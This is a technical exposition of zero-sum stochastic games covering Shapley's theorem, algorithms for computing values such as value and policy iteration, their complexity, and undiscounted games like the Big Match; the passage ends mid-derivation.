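Shapley's solution was to analyse one stage at a time. Suppose we have a guess v(l) of what it is worth to be in each state l. Sorin, in *Discounted Stochastic Games*, describes the basic tool as a family of one-shot games in which these numbers replace the future. In state k, the one-shot game is an ordinary matrix game A(k, v) with entries

r(k, i, j) + γ Σₗ q(l | k, i, j) v(l),

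the payment now plus the discounted guess for the next state. The Shapley operator T turns the guess v into a new guess Tv, whose entry for state k is the value of this matrix game:

(Tv)(k) = val A(k, v).

If the column player has only one action in every state, the row player picks the largest entry, and T is the Bellman operator, the standard tool for one-player decision problems.

The proof starts with a fact about ordinary matrix games. For any two matrices B and C of the same size,

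|val B − val C| ≤ max |bᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ|.

To see why, let d be the right-hand side and let x be an optimal strategy for the row player in C. Against any column, the expected payoff of x is at least val C in C, and therefore at least val C − d in B. So val B ≥ val C − d. Exchanging the two matrices gives val C ≥ val B − d, and the two inequalities together prove the claim.

Now compare two guesses v and w, and write ‖v − w‖ for the largest difference between them in any state. The matrices A(k, v) and A(k, w) contain the same payments, so their entries differ only by

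γ Σₗ q(l | k, i, j) [v(l) − w(l)].

The sum is a weighted average of the differences between the guesses, so its absolute value is at most ‖v − w‖. By the fact about matrix games, the values differ by at most γ‖v − w‖ in every state, so

‖Tv − Tw‖ ≤ γ‖v − w‖.

A map that shrinks all distances by a factor below one is called a contraction, and it always has exactly one fixed point. If we start from any guess v₀ and apply T repeatedly, each step is at most γ times as long as the one before. After n steps, all the remaining steps together cover a distance of at most

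γⁿ‖v₁ − v₀‖/(1 − γ),

so the guesses converge to some v\*. Applying T to v\* doesn't change it. If w\* were another fixed point, then ‖v\* − w\*‖ = ‖Tv\* − Tw\*‖ ≤ γ‖v\* − w\*‖, which is possible only if the distance is zero.

Sorin's *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* derives the contraction another way. Raising the guesses never lowers the values of the matrix games, and raising every guess by c raises every value by γc. If two guesses v and w are at most d apart, v lies between w − d and w + d, so Tv lies between Tw − γd and Tw + γd. The argument also applies to infinite action sets, provided every one-stage game has a value.

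When the first guess is zero, vₙ consists of the values of the game that ends after n stages. So v₁ consists of the values of the matrix games with no future payoffs, and v₂ consists of the values of the two-stage game, in which the players know that one stage will remain after the first.

### Why the fixed point is the value

We now connect v\* to the infinite game. In each state k, let x\*(k) be an optimal strategy for the row player in the matrix game A(k, v\*). Suppose the row player follows the stationary strategy of using x\*(k) whenever the state is k. The column player may use any strategy, including one that depends on the entire history.

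Consider any stage t and any history up to it, and let k be the current state. Given that history, the column player uses some mixed strategy in the current stage. Whatever it is, x\*(k) earns at least the value of A(k, v\*), which is v\*(k) because v\* is a fixed point. So

E[rₜ + γv\*(kₜ₊₁) | history] ≥ v\*(kₜ),

where kₜ is the state at stage t and rₜ is the payment. Now take the average over all histories, multiply by γᵗ⁻¹ and add up the first N stages. The terms with v\* cancel, except for the first and the last, which leaves

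E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴺ⁻¹r_N] ≥ v\*(k₁) − γᴺ E[v\*(k_{N+1})].

As N grows, the last term tends to zero, so the strategy guarantees the row player at least v\*(k₁). Similarly, a column player who plays optimally in each matrix game A(k, v\*) holds the row player to at most v\*(k₁), so v\*(k₁) is the value. Neyman writes out this calculation for a single player in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*.

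Kalogiannis presents the same step using a modified game in which the players stop after t stages and the column player then makes a final payment equal to the fixed-point value of the next state. In this modified game, x\* guarantees exactly v\*. The real game differs only after stage t, and discounting makes that difference as small as we like if t is large enough.

Knowing the history doesn't help the column player, and neither does knowing x\* in advance, because x\*(k) is safe against every mixed strategy in the current stage. More generally, a player facing a known stationary strategy has a one-player decision problem. Neyman proves that such a problem always has a solution that takes one fixed action in each state, so we can find what any stationary strategy guarantees by checking finitely many replies.

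Conversely, a stationary strategy that is optimal from every starting state must be optimal in every matrix game A(k, v\*). If it earned less than v\*(k) against some column j in state k, the column player could play j at the first stage and an optimal strategy afterwards. The row player's expected total from k would then be below v\*(k), so the strategy would not be optimal from k.

### The pennies game solved

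In the pennies game, only the starting state has an unknown value v, since the terminal state is worth 0. The matrix game is

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 + γv | 0 |
| Tails | 0 | 1 |

In a game with positive entries a and b on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the row player makes both columns equally good by choosing the first row with probability b/(a + b), and the value is ab/(a + b). With a = 1 + γv and b = 1, the fixed-point equation is

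v = (1 + γv)/(2 + γv).

For γ = 1/2 this becomes v² + 3v − 2 = 0, whose positive solution is v = (√17 − 3)/2, or about 0.5616. The row player shows heads with probability 1/(2 + γv), or about 0.438, and so does the column player, because the matrix is symmetric.

We can check the row player's guarantee. If the column player always shows tails, the row player wins a penny whenever they also show tails, which has probability 0.5616. If the column player always shows heads, the row player's expected total winnings W satisfy W = 0.438(1 + W/2), which again gives 0.5616. Switching between heads and tails doesn't help the column player either, because whenever the game continues, the row player can again expect 0.5616 from then on.

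Applying the Shapley operator repeatedly gives the following values.

| Applications of T | Guess | Distance from v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5616 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0616 |
| 2 | 0.5556 | 0.0060 |
| 3 | 0.5610 | 0.0006 |

The theorem guarantees that the distance at least halves at each step, but here it falls by a factor of about ten. An error in the guess matters only if the game continues, and under optimal play both players show heads 19 percent of the time. Near the solution, each step therefore multiplies the error by about 0.19 · 1/2, or 0.096.

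Raghavan solves a similar game in which double heads pays 3 pennies, double tails pays 1, and the game continues after either. With the same discount factor, the first three guesses after zero are 0.75, 0.977 and 1.043, and the value is about 1.070. The error now shrinks more slowly, to about 0.29 times its previous size at each step, because play continues 58 percent of the time.

In both games, all the payments and probabilities are rational but the values are not. A matrix game with rational entries always has a rational value. Finding the exact value of a stochastic game therefore cannot, in general, be reduced to solving a matrix game whose entries are computed from the stochastic game's data by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

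The optimal strategies also take the future into account. A row player who ignored it would see a matrix with two ones on the diagonal and toss a fair coin. The column player could then hold the row player to 0.5 by always showing tails. Patience affects optimal play as follows.

| Discount factor | Value | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.438 |
| 0.9 | 0.607 | 0.393 |
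| 0.99 | 0.617 | 0.383 |

As the players become more patient, double heads becomes more valuable but the row player shows heads less often, for the same reason as in ordinary matching pennies with a higher prize for heads.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem depends on five assumptions.

- There are two players. The operator needs a value for the game in each state, and a game among three players generally has none. Raghavan reports that Fink and Takahashi independently proved that discounted games with more players have Nash equilibria in stationary strategies, but these equilibria can have different payoffs.
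- The game is zero-sum. This includes the discounting, so both players must have the same discount factor. If the row player's factor is 0.9 and the column player's is 0.5, both prefer a payment of 1 penny tomorrow to a payment of 0.7 pennies today, and their interests are no longer opposed.
- There are finitely many states and actions. This keeps the payments bounded and ensures that every matrix game has a value and optimal strategies. If two players each name a whole number and the higher one wins, for example, the game has no value even for a single stage.
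- The future is discounted, or the game has a positive chance of stopping at every stage. Without this, T may not be a contraction. If γ = 1, a state that pays nothing and always leads back to itself gives the equation v = v, which every number solves. Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, proved that finite games without discounting do have a value, but the players may need strategies that depend on the history.
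- Both players observe the current state. *Shapley-Snow kernels, multiparameter eigenvalue problems and stochastic games* (2018) credits Shapley with the observation that this is what makes stationary strategies sufficient. Players who can't see the state have to infer it from what has happened, and Sorin notes that the usual one-stage recursion is then no longer available.

The model also requires the transition probabilities to depend only on the current state and actions. If something from the past matters, such as whether a player has already used up a resource, we can include it in the state, though this increases the number of states.

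Shapley's theorem allows the stopping probabilities to differ between states and actions, as they did in his own model. It also doesn't require the players to observe each other's past actions. Attia and Oliu-Barton point out that observing them is irrelevant in discounted games, whereas without discounting the existence of the value relies on observing the payments.

### What a player who knows the game can count on

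A player who knows every payment, every transition probability and the discount factor can compute v\* as accurately as they like and then solve one matrix game per state. The resulting strategy gives them at least the value in expectation, however the opponent plays. To follow it, they only need to look at the current state and randomise with the probabilities computed for that state.

The guarantee also holds from every stage onward. If the game is in state k, even after the player has made a mistake or been unlucky, playing the optimal strategy from then on still secures v\*(k), because the proof works from any starting state and after any history.

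The row player can still do badly in an individual game. When both players play optimally in the pennies game, they show different faces at the first stage 49 percent of the time, and the row player then gets nothing. The optimal strategy also doesn't exploit weak opponents. Against a column player who always shows heads, the row player earns 0.5616 with the optimal strategy but would earn 2 by always showing heads.

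Small errors in the payments have a limited effect. If a player's figures are all within ε of the true payments, the discounted total for any pair of strategies is off by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

If each payment is known to within ε, the computed value is off by at most ε/(1 − γ). An optimal strategy computed from these inexact payments guarantees at least the true value minus 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.2 when γ = 0.99 and at most 0.004 when γ = 1/2.

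An error in the discount factor can be more costly. In one of Renault's examples, the players again have two actions each, and the game continues only if both choose their first action, in which case nobody pays. If exactly one player chooses their first action, the column player pays 1 and the game ends. If both choose their second action, the game ends with no payment. The value is

v = 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)),

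and the row player should choose the second action with probability 1 − v. For γ = 0.99 the value is 0.909, and the row player chooses the second action 9 percent of the time. Someone who believed that γ was 0.9999 would choose it only 1 percent of the time. A column player could respond by always choosing the first action, and the payment would then come so late that it would be worth only 0.5 on average.

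The theorem gives no learning rule for players who start without this knowledge. Repeated application of the Shapley operator uses the complete description of the game and is done before anyone plays. Running a no-regret algorithm separately in each state is not an obvious substitute, because the entries of the matrix game A(k, v\*) include the values of later states, which the players never observe. While both players are still learning, the value of reaching a state also changes with the strategies they use there, so the learner in one state faces a matrix that keeps changing.

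## Computing the value of a stochastic game

A linear program gives the exact value of a matrix game but not of every stochastic game, since a stochastic game's value can be irrational even when its data are rational. The usual methods instead compute successive approximations that should converge to the value, but some of the fastest can cycle forever.

### Value iteration

The simplest method, value iteration, applies the Shapley operator T repeatedly, starting from a guess of zero for every state.

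If every payment lies between −1 and 1, no state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ) in absolute value, so the first guess is off by at most that much. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ. After n rounds the error is therefore at most γⁿ/(1 − γ), which is no more than ε once

n ≥ ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / ln(1/γ).

| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Rounds for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
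| 0.9 | 10 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 11,500 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | about 138,000 |

At γ = 0.99, halving the error takes only 69 more rounds, but the number of rounds grows slightly faster than 1/(1 − γ) as γ approaches 1. Each round solves one matrix game per state, so a game with 1,000 states and γ = 0.999 could require solving 11.5 million linear programs.

These are worst-case counts, and we can often stop earlier by watching the residual ‖Tv − v‖, the largest change that one more round would make. Since

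‖v − v\*‖ ≤ ‖v − Tv‖ + ‖Tv − Tv\*‖ ≤ ‖v − Tv‖ + γ‖v − v\*‖,

the error of v is at most the residual divided by 1 − γ. In the pennies game, the guess moves from 0.5556 to 0.5610 in the third round, so 0.5556 is within 0.011 of the value. (The true error is 0.006.) The residual also limits how badly the players can do. If both use optimal strategies for the matrix games A(k, v), neither can gain more than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the residual by deviating, as Badger, Huang and Petrik (2025) prove in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*.

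### Policy iteration

Each round of value iteration extends the horizon by only one stage. Policy iteration, which Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp introduced for two-player games in 1966, evaluates a whole stationary strategy at once. Each round of policy iteration has two steps.

1. Solve the matrix game A(k, v) in every state. The row player's optimal strategies together form a stationary strategy x.
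2. Compute what x guarantees from each state when the column player replies as well as possible, and use these amounts as the next guess.

The second step is a one-player decision problem because x is fixed. Hoffman and Karp worked with long-run averages, and Denardo extended the method to discounted games a year later, according to *Smoothed Analysis of Policy Iteration and Value Iteration* (Loff and Skomra, 2026).

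For discounted games, the guesses never decrease after the first round. Suppose v is what some strategy guarantees. That strategy earns at least v(k) in the matrix game A(k, v), so the value of this game is at least v(k), and Tv ≥ v in every state. The next strategy x′ is optimal in these matrix games, so it earns Tv if the future is worth v. Playing x′ in the future is worth at least v, so x′ guarantees at least Tv. The new guess therefore lies between Tv and v\*, and its error is at most γ times the old one. This means each round of policy iteration shrinks the error by at least the factor in the worst-case bound for value iteration.

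In 1969 Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a cheaper second step. They also fix the column player's strategy y from the matrix games, and take as the next guess the value of playing x against y forever. This only requires solving the linear system

v = r(x, y) + γQ(x, y)v.

The method amounts to Newton's method for the equation Tv = v. Newton's method replaces a curve with its tangent at the current guess, then solves the equation using the tangent to get the next guess. Holding both strategies fixed does the same here, because small changes in the guess have little effect on which strategies are optimal.

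Raghavan's variant of the pennies game shows how much this can help. In this variant, double heads pays 3 pennies and play continues after any match. The discount factor is 1/2, and all three methods start from a guess of zero.

| Round | Error of value iteration | Error of Hoffman–Karp | Error of Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.213 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.093 | 0.036 | 0.000005 |
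| 3 | 0.027 | 0.006 | less than 10⁻¹² |

### When Newton's method goes round in circles

The fast method doesn't always converge, as van der Wal showed in 1978. The following game is equivalent to an example in *Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games* (2022). It has one state, and each entry gives the payment and the probability that the game continues.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
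| Top | 3, continue with 3/4 | 6, continue with 1/4 |
| Bottom | 2, continue with 3/4 | 1, continue with 3/4 |

At a guess of 0, the optimal choices are top and left. Playing them forever gives a value of 3/(1 − 3/4) = 12, which becomes the next guess. At 12, the matrix game has entries 12 and 9 in the top row and 11 and 10 in the bottom row, so the players switch to bottom and right. Playing those forever gives a value of 4. At 4, the players switch back to top and left, so the guess alternates between 12 and 4 forever. The true value is 8, with the row player choosing top and the column player choosing right. The Shapley operator here is piecewise linear, with slope 3/4 below 6 and above 10 and slope 1/4 in between. The tangents at 4 and 12 both overshoot the middle part, where the solution lies.

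Value iteration solves this game without trouble. Hoffman–Karp finds the value, 8, in a single round by evaluating top against right, the column player's best reply.

Filar and Tolwinski tried to repair the Newton method in 1991 by shortening its steps. They measured progress by the sum of the squared residuals over all states. If a full step didn't reduce this sum enough, they shortened it until it did. They published a proof that their modified method converges.

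Badger and colleagues found a game in which the search for a shorter step never ends. It has three states, γ is 0.6, and only the column player has a choice. In state 1 the column player receives √2/2 and moves to either state 2 or state 3. The column player receives 1/2 in state 2, or pays 1/2 in state 3, at every stage forever. The column player should therefore choose state 2, but when every guess is zero, both states appear equally good to the algorithm, and it may pick state 3.

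The sum of squared residuals starts at 1. If the column player really went to state 3, moving a fraction t of the way along the Newton step would reduce the sum to (1 − t)². But as soon as the guesses for states 2 and 3 differ, state 2 looks better, and the actual sum is about

1 + 0.12t + 1.13t².

This is greater than 1 for every positive t, so no step is short enough. The proof did not account for kinks in the sum, where the predicted slope is wrong. If the algorithm broke the tie the other way, it would solve this game in one step. But starting from another constant guess leaves the same tie. Badger and colleagues suspect that in other games the method could approach a kink in ever smaller steps without starting at one.

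Their replacement, residual conditioned policy iteration, checks each Newton step before using it. If the step shrinks the residual by at least a factor of γ, the algorithm keeps the new guess. Otherwise it either improves the new guess with a few rounds of value iteration or discards it and applies the Shapley operator to the old one. The residual therefore shrinks by at least a factor of γ in every round, so in the worst case the method needs no more rounds than value iteration. In the game with the loop, the simplest version accepts 12, rejects 4, uses T(12) = 10 instead, and reaches 8 within two more rounds.

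Badger and colleagues timed the methods on small games and on larger ones with 200 to 1,000 states. The median times in seconds were as follows.

| Method | Small games | Large games |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 3.4 | 253 |
| Hoffman–Karp | 0.5 | not run |
| Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Filar–Tolwinski | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Residual conditioned policy iteration | 0.3 | 2.3 |

According to the abstract, the new method is "several orders of magnitude" faster than other convergent algorithms. It was about 110 times faster than value iteration on large games, but less than twice as fast as Hoffman–Karp on small ones. The speed comes from the Newton steps, since the method without the protective check took just as long. The check matters on harder problems, such as inventory planning in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities. On those problems, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's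 method got stuck in a loop, while the new one converged.

In *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Winnicki and Srikant (2023) achieve convergence differently, by combining value iteration with a fixed number of evaluation steps that take little computation. This avoids solving a one-player decision problem in every round. In the tests by Badger and colleagues, the algorithm took 1.0 second on small games.

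### Games in which players take turns

In a turn-based game, only one player has a choice in each state. Each matrix game then has a single row or a single column, so its value is the smallest or largest entry, and neither player needs to randomise. Once both players have fixed a pure stationary strategy, the values solve a linear system. The value of a turn-based game with rational data is therefore rational, and the hard part is finding optimal strategies among exponentially many.

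Anne Condon's simple stochastic games, from 1992, are a standard example. A token moves from each state to one of two successors, and depending on the state, the move is determined by the first player, the second player or a fair coin toss. The first player wants the token to reach a target, and the value is the probability that it does under optimal play. A pair of strategies that are best replies to each other is a short proof of the value, because a linear program can check each reply, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding such a pair.

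For a fixed discount factor, policy iteration runs in polynomial time. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick proved in 2013 that it is even strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations depends on the number of states and actions but not on the number of digits in the payments. A short version of the argument uses the fact that each round of policy iteration multiplies the error by at most γ.

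The shortfall of an action is the amount a player loses by using it once and playing optimally afterwards. Suppose the largest shortfall among the actions in the row player's current strategy is R > 0. A player who always uses actions with shortfalls up to R loses at most R/(1 − γ), so the current error is at most that. After k more rounds, the error is at most γᵏR/(1 − γ). Any strategy that uses the action with shortfall R has an error of at least R in that state, so once γᵏ < 1 − γ, the row player's strategy can never include that action again.

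At γ = 0.9 this takes 22 rounds. If the row player has 100 states with two actions each, at most 100 actions have a positive shortfall, so policy iteration finds an optimal strategy within about 2,200 rounds. *Policy iteration for perfect information stochastic mean payoff games* (2013) uses a similar elimination argument for a class of games with long-run average payoffs.

With one player, the bound no longer depends on γ, because a one-player discounted problem is a linear program. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that linear programs can be solved in strongly polynomial time, as Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* The same result covers matrix games. For two-player turn-based games, the bound on policy iteration still grows with 1/(1 − γ), which is exponential in the number of digits of γ when γ is very close to 1. Researchers have constructed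 games on which the best-known versions of both value iteration and policy iteration take exponential time.

In practice these algorithms usually work well. Loff and Skomra offer an explanation for games whose transitions involve no chance. They take any such game with payments between −1 and 1 and add independent normal noise with standard deviation ρ to each payment. With high probability, a version of policy iteration then solves the game in time polynomial in the number of states and 1/ρ. Spielman and Teng explained the speed of the simplex method for linear programming in the same way in 2004.

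The noise helps because it separates good strategies from nearly good ones. In the worst case, γ must be exponentially close to 1 before the discounted game has the same optimal strategies as the game with long-run average payoffs. With noise added, 1/(1 − γ) only needs to be polynomially large, and policy iteration is fast for such γ. An earlier paper by Loff and Skomra assumed that the players could not confine the game to two separate regions, one favouring each player. The new analysis drops this condition and also covers three value-iteration methods. These methods average successive guesses or combine them with the starting guess because the undiscounted Shapley operator is not a contraction.

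Another approach translates simple stochastic games into semidefinite feasibility, the problem of deciding whether unknowns can be chosen so that a matrix whose entries depend linearly on them has no negative eigenvalues. The translation replaces each value v by x = bᵛ for an enormous number b. Suppose a coin toss leads to states with values u and w, and let y = bᵘ and z = bʷ. The condition v ≤ (u + w)/2 becomes x² ≤ yz, which holds exactly when the matrix with y and z on the diagonal and x elsewhere has no negative eigenvalue. If the first player chooses between the two states instead, the condition v ≤ max(u, w) becomes approximately x ≤ y + z, since the larger power is far greater than the smaller. The translation takes polynomial time, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for exact semidefinite feasibility either.

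The biggest recent advance came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). The release contained 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems (Fortnow, 2026, *Open No More*). Quasipolynomial time, such as n raised to the power log n, grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The best earlier bound on the number of rounds of policy iteration was roughly 2 to the power √n. A polynomial-time algorithm was still an open problem as of November 2026, according to *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026).

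### Simultaneous moves and the limits of exact solution

When both players move at once, the value in general has no short exact description. For games with n states and at most m actions per player, Asadi and Chatterjee use the fact that the long-run average value, which the next section defines, is a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients and degree at most mⁿ. With ten states and two actions, the degree can reach 1,024. We can still ask for an approximation, or ask whether the value is at least some threshold.

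A certificate for an approximate value consists of a strategy for each player and a bound on what each strategy guarantees. In the pennies game, suppose the row player shows heads with probability 0.44 and claims that the game is worth at least L = 0.56. This strategy earns 0.56 against tails and 0.44 · (1 + L/2) ≈ 0.563 against heads. Both are at least L, so by the calculation behind Shapley's theorem the strategy guarantees 0.56. A column player who shows heads with probability 0.438 can certify an upper bound of 0.562 in the same way. The value therefore lies between 0.56 and 0.562, and checking this takes four small calculations.

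For long-run averages, the numbers in such certificates can be too long to write out in full. Good strategies may need probabilities as small as 2 to the power −2ⁿ, which takes over a trillion binary digits when n is 40. Asadi and Chatterjee store each number as a sum of a few powers of two, with plus or minus signs, and write only the exponents in binary. They can then add, subtract, multiply and compare these numbers exactly in polynomial time.

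The proof must also show that suitable bounds L exist in this format. It obtains them by applying an increasing convex function that never exceeds its input to the true values. The average of such a function over the possible next states is at least the function of the average, so the inequalities that make a certificate valid still hold. A piecewise linear function with many short pieces can satisfy these conditions and also give bounds that are short to write. Simply rounding the true values down may fail, because the values of different states can be extremely close together, and rounding them unevenly can break the inequalities.

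Their results change the known bounds for long-run average payoffs as follows.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate the value | TFNP with an NP oracle | TFNP |
| Decide whether the value reaches a threshold | in PSPACE | in both ∃ℝ and co-∃ℝ |
| Difficulty of deciding | SQRT-SUM-hard | PosSLP-hard |

The classes have the following meanings.

- **NP** contains yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For coNP, every "no" has one.
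- **TFNP** contains search problems that always have a solution, where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. With an NP oracle, the checker may also get instant answers to any problem in NP.
- **PSPACE** contains problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps in exponential time.
- **∃ℝ** contains problems that reduce to asking whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers. For co-∃ℝ, the question is whether they have none.
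- **SQRT-SUM** is the problem of comparing a sum of square roots of whole numbers with a given number. Nobody knows whether it is in NP.
- **PosSLP** asks whether a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications ends in a positive number. This can be hard because squaring 2 forty times already gives a number with 331 billion digits.

The hardness proof builds games that do arithmetic. Let x and y be the first player's probability of winning minus the probability of losing in two smaller games. In a new state, each player picks one of two actions, and the first player's probability of winning is

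| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3/4 + (x − y)/8 | 1/4 + (x + y)/8 |
| Bottom | 1/4 − (x + y)/8 | 3/4 − (x − y)/8 |

If the first player chooses top with probability 1/2 + y/4, the probability of winning is 1/2 + xy/16 against either column, and the second player can keep it from going higher. The new game therefore multiplies x by y, up to a constant factor. Other states add and subtract, so a game can simulate any PosSLP calculation. This works even if every transition is deterministic, both players have two actions, and every play ends.

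Forty successive multiplications can produce a game whose value differs from 1/2 only after about a trillion decimal places. Deciding whether the value is at least 1/2 depends on those digits, but approximating it to a thousand places does not.

In a discounted game with γ written in binary, approximating the value belongs to an even smaller class, UEOPL, which contains problems equivalent to following a single path to its unique end. UEOPL lies inside PPAD, so a polynomial-time method for finding Nash equilibria of general two-player games would also approximate the values of Shapley's games in polynomial time.

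## Stochastic games without discounting

Shapley's theorem requires discounting, or a positive chance of stopping at every stage. Some games have neither, and the players care about their average payoff over a very long time. Such a game still has a value, but a player may be unable to guarantee a payoff close to it with a stationary strategy.

### Three ways to evaluate a long game

The first criterion is the discounted total, which we now multiply by λ = 1 − γ to put it on the same scale as a single payment. A small λ means that the players are patient.

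A second criterion is the average payment over n stages, where both players know n. A third applies when neither player knows how long the game will last. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) calls a strategy uniformly ε-optimal if it comes within ε of the value in every sufficiently long game.

Without discounting, the Shapley operator never increases the distance between two guesses but need not shrink it, so Shapley's proof no longer applies. Applying the operator n times to a guess of zero gives the total payoff of the n-stage game, which usually grows without limit. Dividing by n gives the average value vₙ. The same calculation gives each player an optimal Markov strategy, but players must know how many stages are left to use it.

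### The Big Match

Gillette introduced the standard example, the Big Match, in 1957. It is matching pennies, except that once the row player shows heads, the result of that stage repeats forever.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 forever | 0 forever |
| Tails | 0, play again | 1, play again |

The discounted value is 1/2 for every λ. To check this, suppose that playing again is worth 1/2. The row player then faces a matrix game with entries 1 and 0 for heads, and (1 − λ)/2 and (1 + λ)/2 for tails. Showing heads with probability

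p = λ/(1 + λ)

earns exactly 1/2 against either column, and the column player can prevent more by tossing a fair coin. So 1/2 is the fixed point of the Shapley operator. At λ = 0.01, the row player shows heads about once in 101 stages. The n-stage game is also worth 1/2, and the row player's optimal strategy is to show heads with probability 1/(m + 1) when m stages are left.

In the long-run average game, the column player can still hold the row player to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin at each stage, but every stationary strategy of the row player guarantees only 0. If the row player shows heads with positive probability, the column player can show tails at every stage, and the row player will eventually show heads and get 0 forever. If the row player never shows heads, the column player can show heads at every stage, and the row player gets 0 each time.

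Using a different probability at each stage doesn't help. If the probabilities of heads add up to infinity, the row player is certain to show heads eventually, and a column player who always shows tails wins as before. If their sum is finite, the probabilities after some stage add up to less than 0.01. The column player can show tails until that stage and heads afterwards, which keeps the long-run average to at most 0.01. A good strategy must therefore respond to what the column player has done.

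### Blackwell and Ferguson's rule

David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found such a strategy in 1968. Let m be the number of times the column player has shown tails minus the number of times they have shown heads, and fix a whole number M. At each stage, the row player shows heads with probability

1/(m + M + 1)².

Renault (2015) explains the intuition in *Zero-sum Stochastic Games*. If the column player has mostly shown tails, the row player has been earning well and has little reason to risk heads. If the column player has mostly shown heads, the row player has earned little, but playing heads is now more attractive.

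If M = 9, the first probability is 1/100. If the column player always shows heads, the probability rises to 1/81, 1/64 and so on, reaching 1 at the tenth stage. The row player therefore earns 0 for at most nine stages and 1 at every stage after that. If the column player always shows tails, the probability falls so quickly that the row player has only a 10 percent chance of ever showing heads, and a row player who never does earns 1 at every stage. The column player does better by showing tails for the first half of a long game and heads for the second, which holds the row player to about 0.45.

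Renault proves that no column player can do much better than this. Over T stages, the row player's average payoff is at least

M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T).

The proof values the position at 1/2 while play continues, and at 1 or 0 once the result has become permanent. We want to show that the expected value of the position never falls below M/(2(M + 1)), by induction on the number of stages. If the column player starts with heads, the row player gets 1 forever with probability 1/(M + 1)², and otherwise continues as if M were one smaller. The expected value is then at least

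1/(M + 1)² + [1 − 1/(M + 1)²] · (M − 1)/(2M) = M/(2(M + 1)).

If the column player starts with tails, the row player either gets 0 forever or continues as if M were one larger, and the same calculation gives M/(2(M + 1)). While play continues, m can't fall below −M, so the row player's actual winnings are never more than M/2 behind half a penny per stage, which accounts for the second term in the guarantee.

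With M = 99, the row player guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.49 over 10,000 stages, and the guarantee approaches 0.495 as the game gets longer. The row player must see the column player's actions but doesn't need to know the game's length in advance. Renault notes that without seeing those actions, the discounted and n-stage values are still 1/2, but no single strategy guarantees close to 1/2 in all long games.

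### The limit of the discounted values

The discounted value is the same for every λ in the Big Match, but usually it changes with λ. Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that it always converges as λ tends to zero. The values and optimal strategies of a discounted game are the solutions of finitely many polynomial inequalities in which λ also appears. A theorem about such systems allows us to eliminate the strategies, leaving polynomial conditions on λ and the values alone. It follows that, for small λ, the value of each state is a series

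c₀ + c₁λ^(1/q) + c₂λ^(2/q) + …

for some whole number q, so it tends to c₀. In Renault's earlier example, where the value is 1/(1 + √λ), the series is 1 − √λ + λ − … and the limit is 1. The n-stage values converge to the same limit.

Blackwell proved a stronger result for the one-player case in 1962: some pure stationary strategy is optimal for every sufficiently small λ. In the Big Match, by contrast, the row player's optimal strategy is different for every λ.

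Attia and Oliu-Barton found a formula for the limit, which had been an open problem for nearly 40 years. They start from their ratio of two determinants for the discounted payoff from a given state, d(i, j)/d₀(i, j), where i and j are pure stationary strategies. For any number z, they form a matrix game with one row for each pure stationary strategy i, one column for each j, and entries

d(i, j) − z · d₀(i, j).

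The value of this matrix game falls as z rises, and it is zero exactly when z is the discounted value. Mixing over pure stationary strategies gave the wrong answer in the pennies game because the payoff was a ratio. Here each determinant is linear in the mixture a player uses in each state, so this problem does not arise.

The Big Match has three states: the start, and the two states in which the row player gets 1 or 0 forever. For the start, the matrix is

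| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | λ²(1 − z) | −λ²z |
| Tails | −λ³z | λ³(1 − z) |

For z between 0 and 1, its value is λ³(1 − 2z)/(1 + λ), which is zero at z = 1/2. To find the value of the undiscounted game, Attia and Oliu-Barton divide by λⁿ, where n is now the number of states, and let λ tend to zero. In the Big Match the limit is 1 − 2z. In general the limit may be infinite, but it changes sign at exactly one z, which is the value of the undiscounted game.

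A computer can find that point by repeatedly halving an interval, but the matrix grows quickly. With ten states and two actions per player in each state, it has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns.

### A value for all long games

Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that one strategy can work for all small λ, which does not follow from convergence of the values alone. For every finite two-player zero-sum stochastic game and every ε > 0, each player has a strategy that comes within ε of the limit value in every game longer than some number of stages N, whatever the opponent does. They also prove that the same strategy does so for the long-run average payoff in an infinite game. They credit Monash with an independent but weaker result, in which N may depend on the opponent's strategy.

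The row player's strategy uses a discount rate that changes during play. In the version by Hansen and colleagues, payments lie between 0 and 1, and the row player keeps a counter s that starts at a large number L. At each stage, the row player follows an optimal stationary strategy for the discount rate

λ(s) = 1/(s ln² s).

If the payment is r and the next state is l, the counter then changes on average by

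r − v_λ(l) + ε/2,

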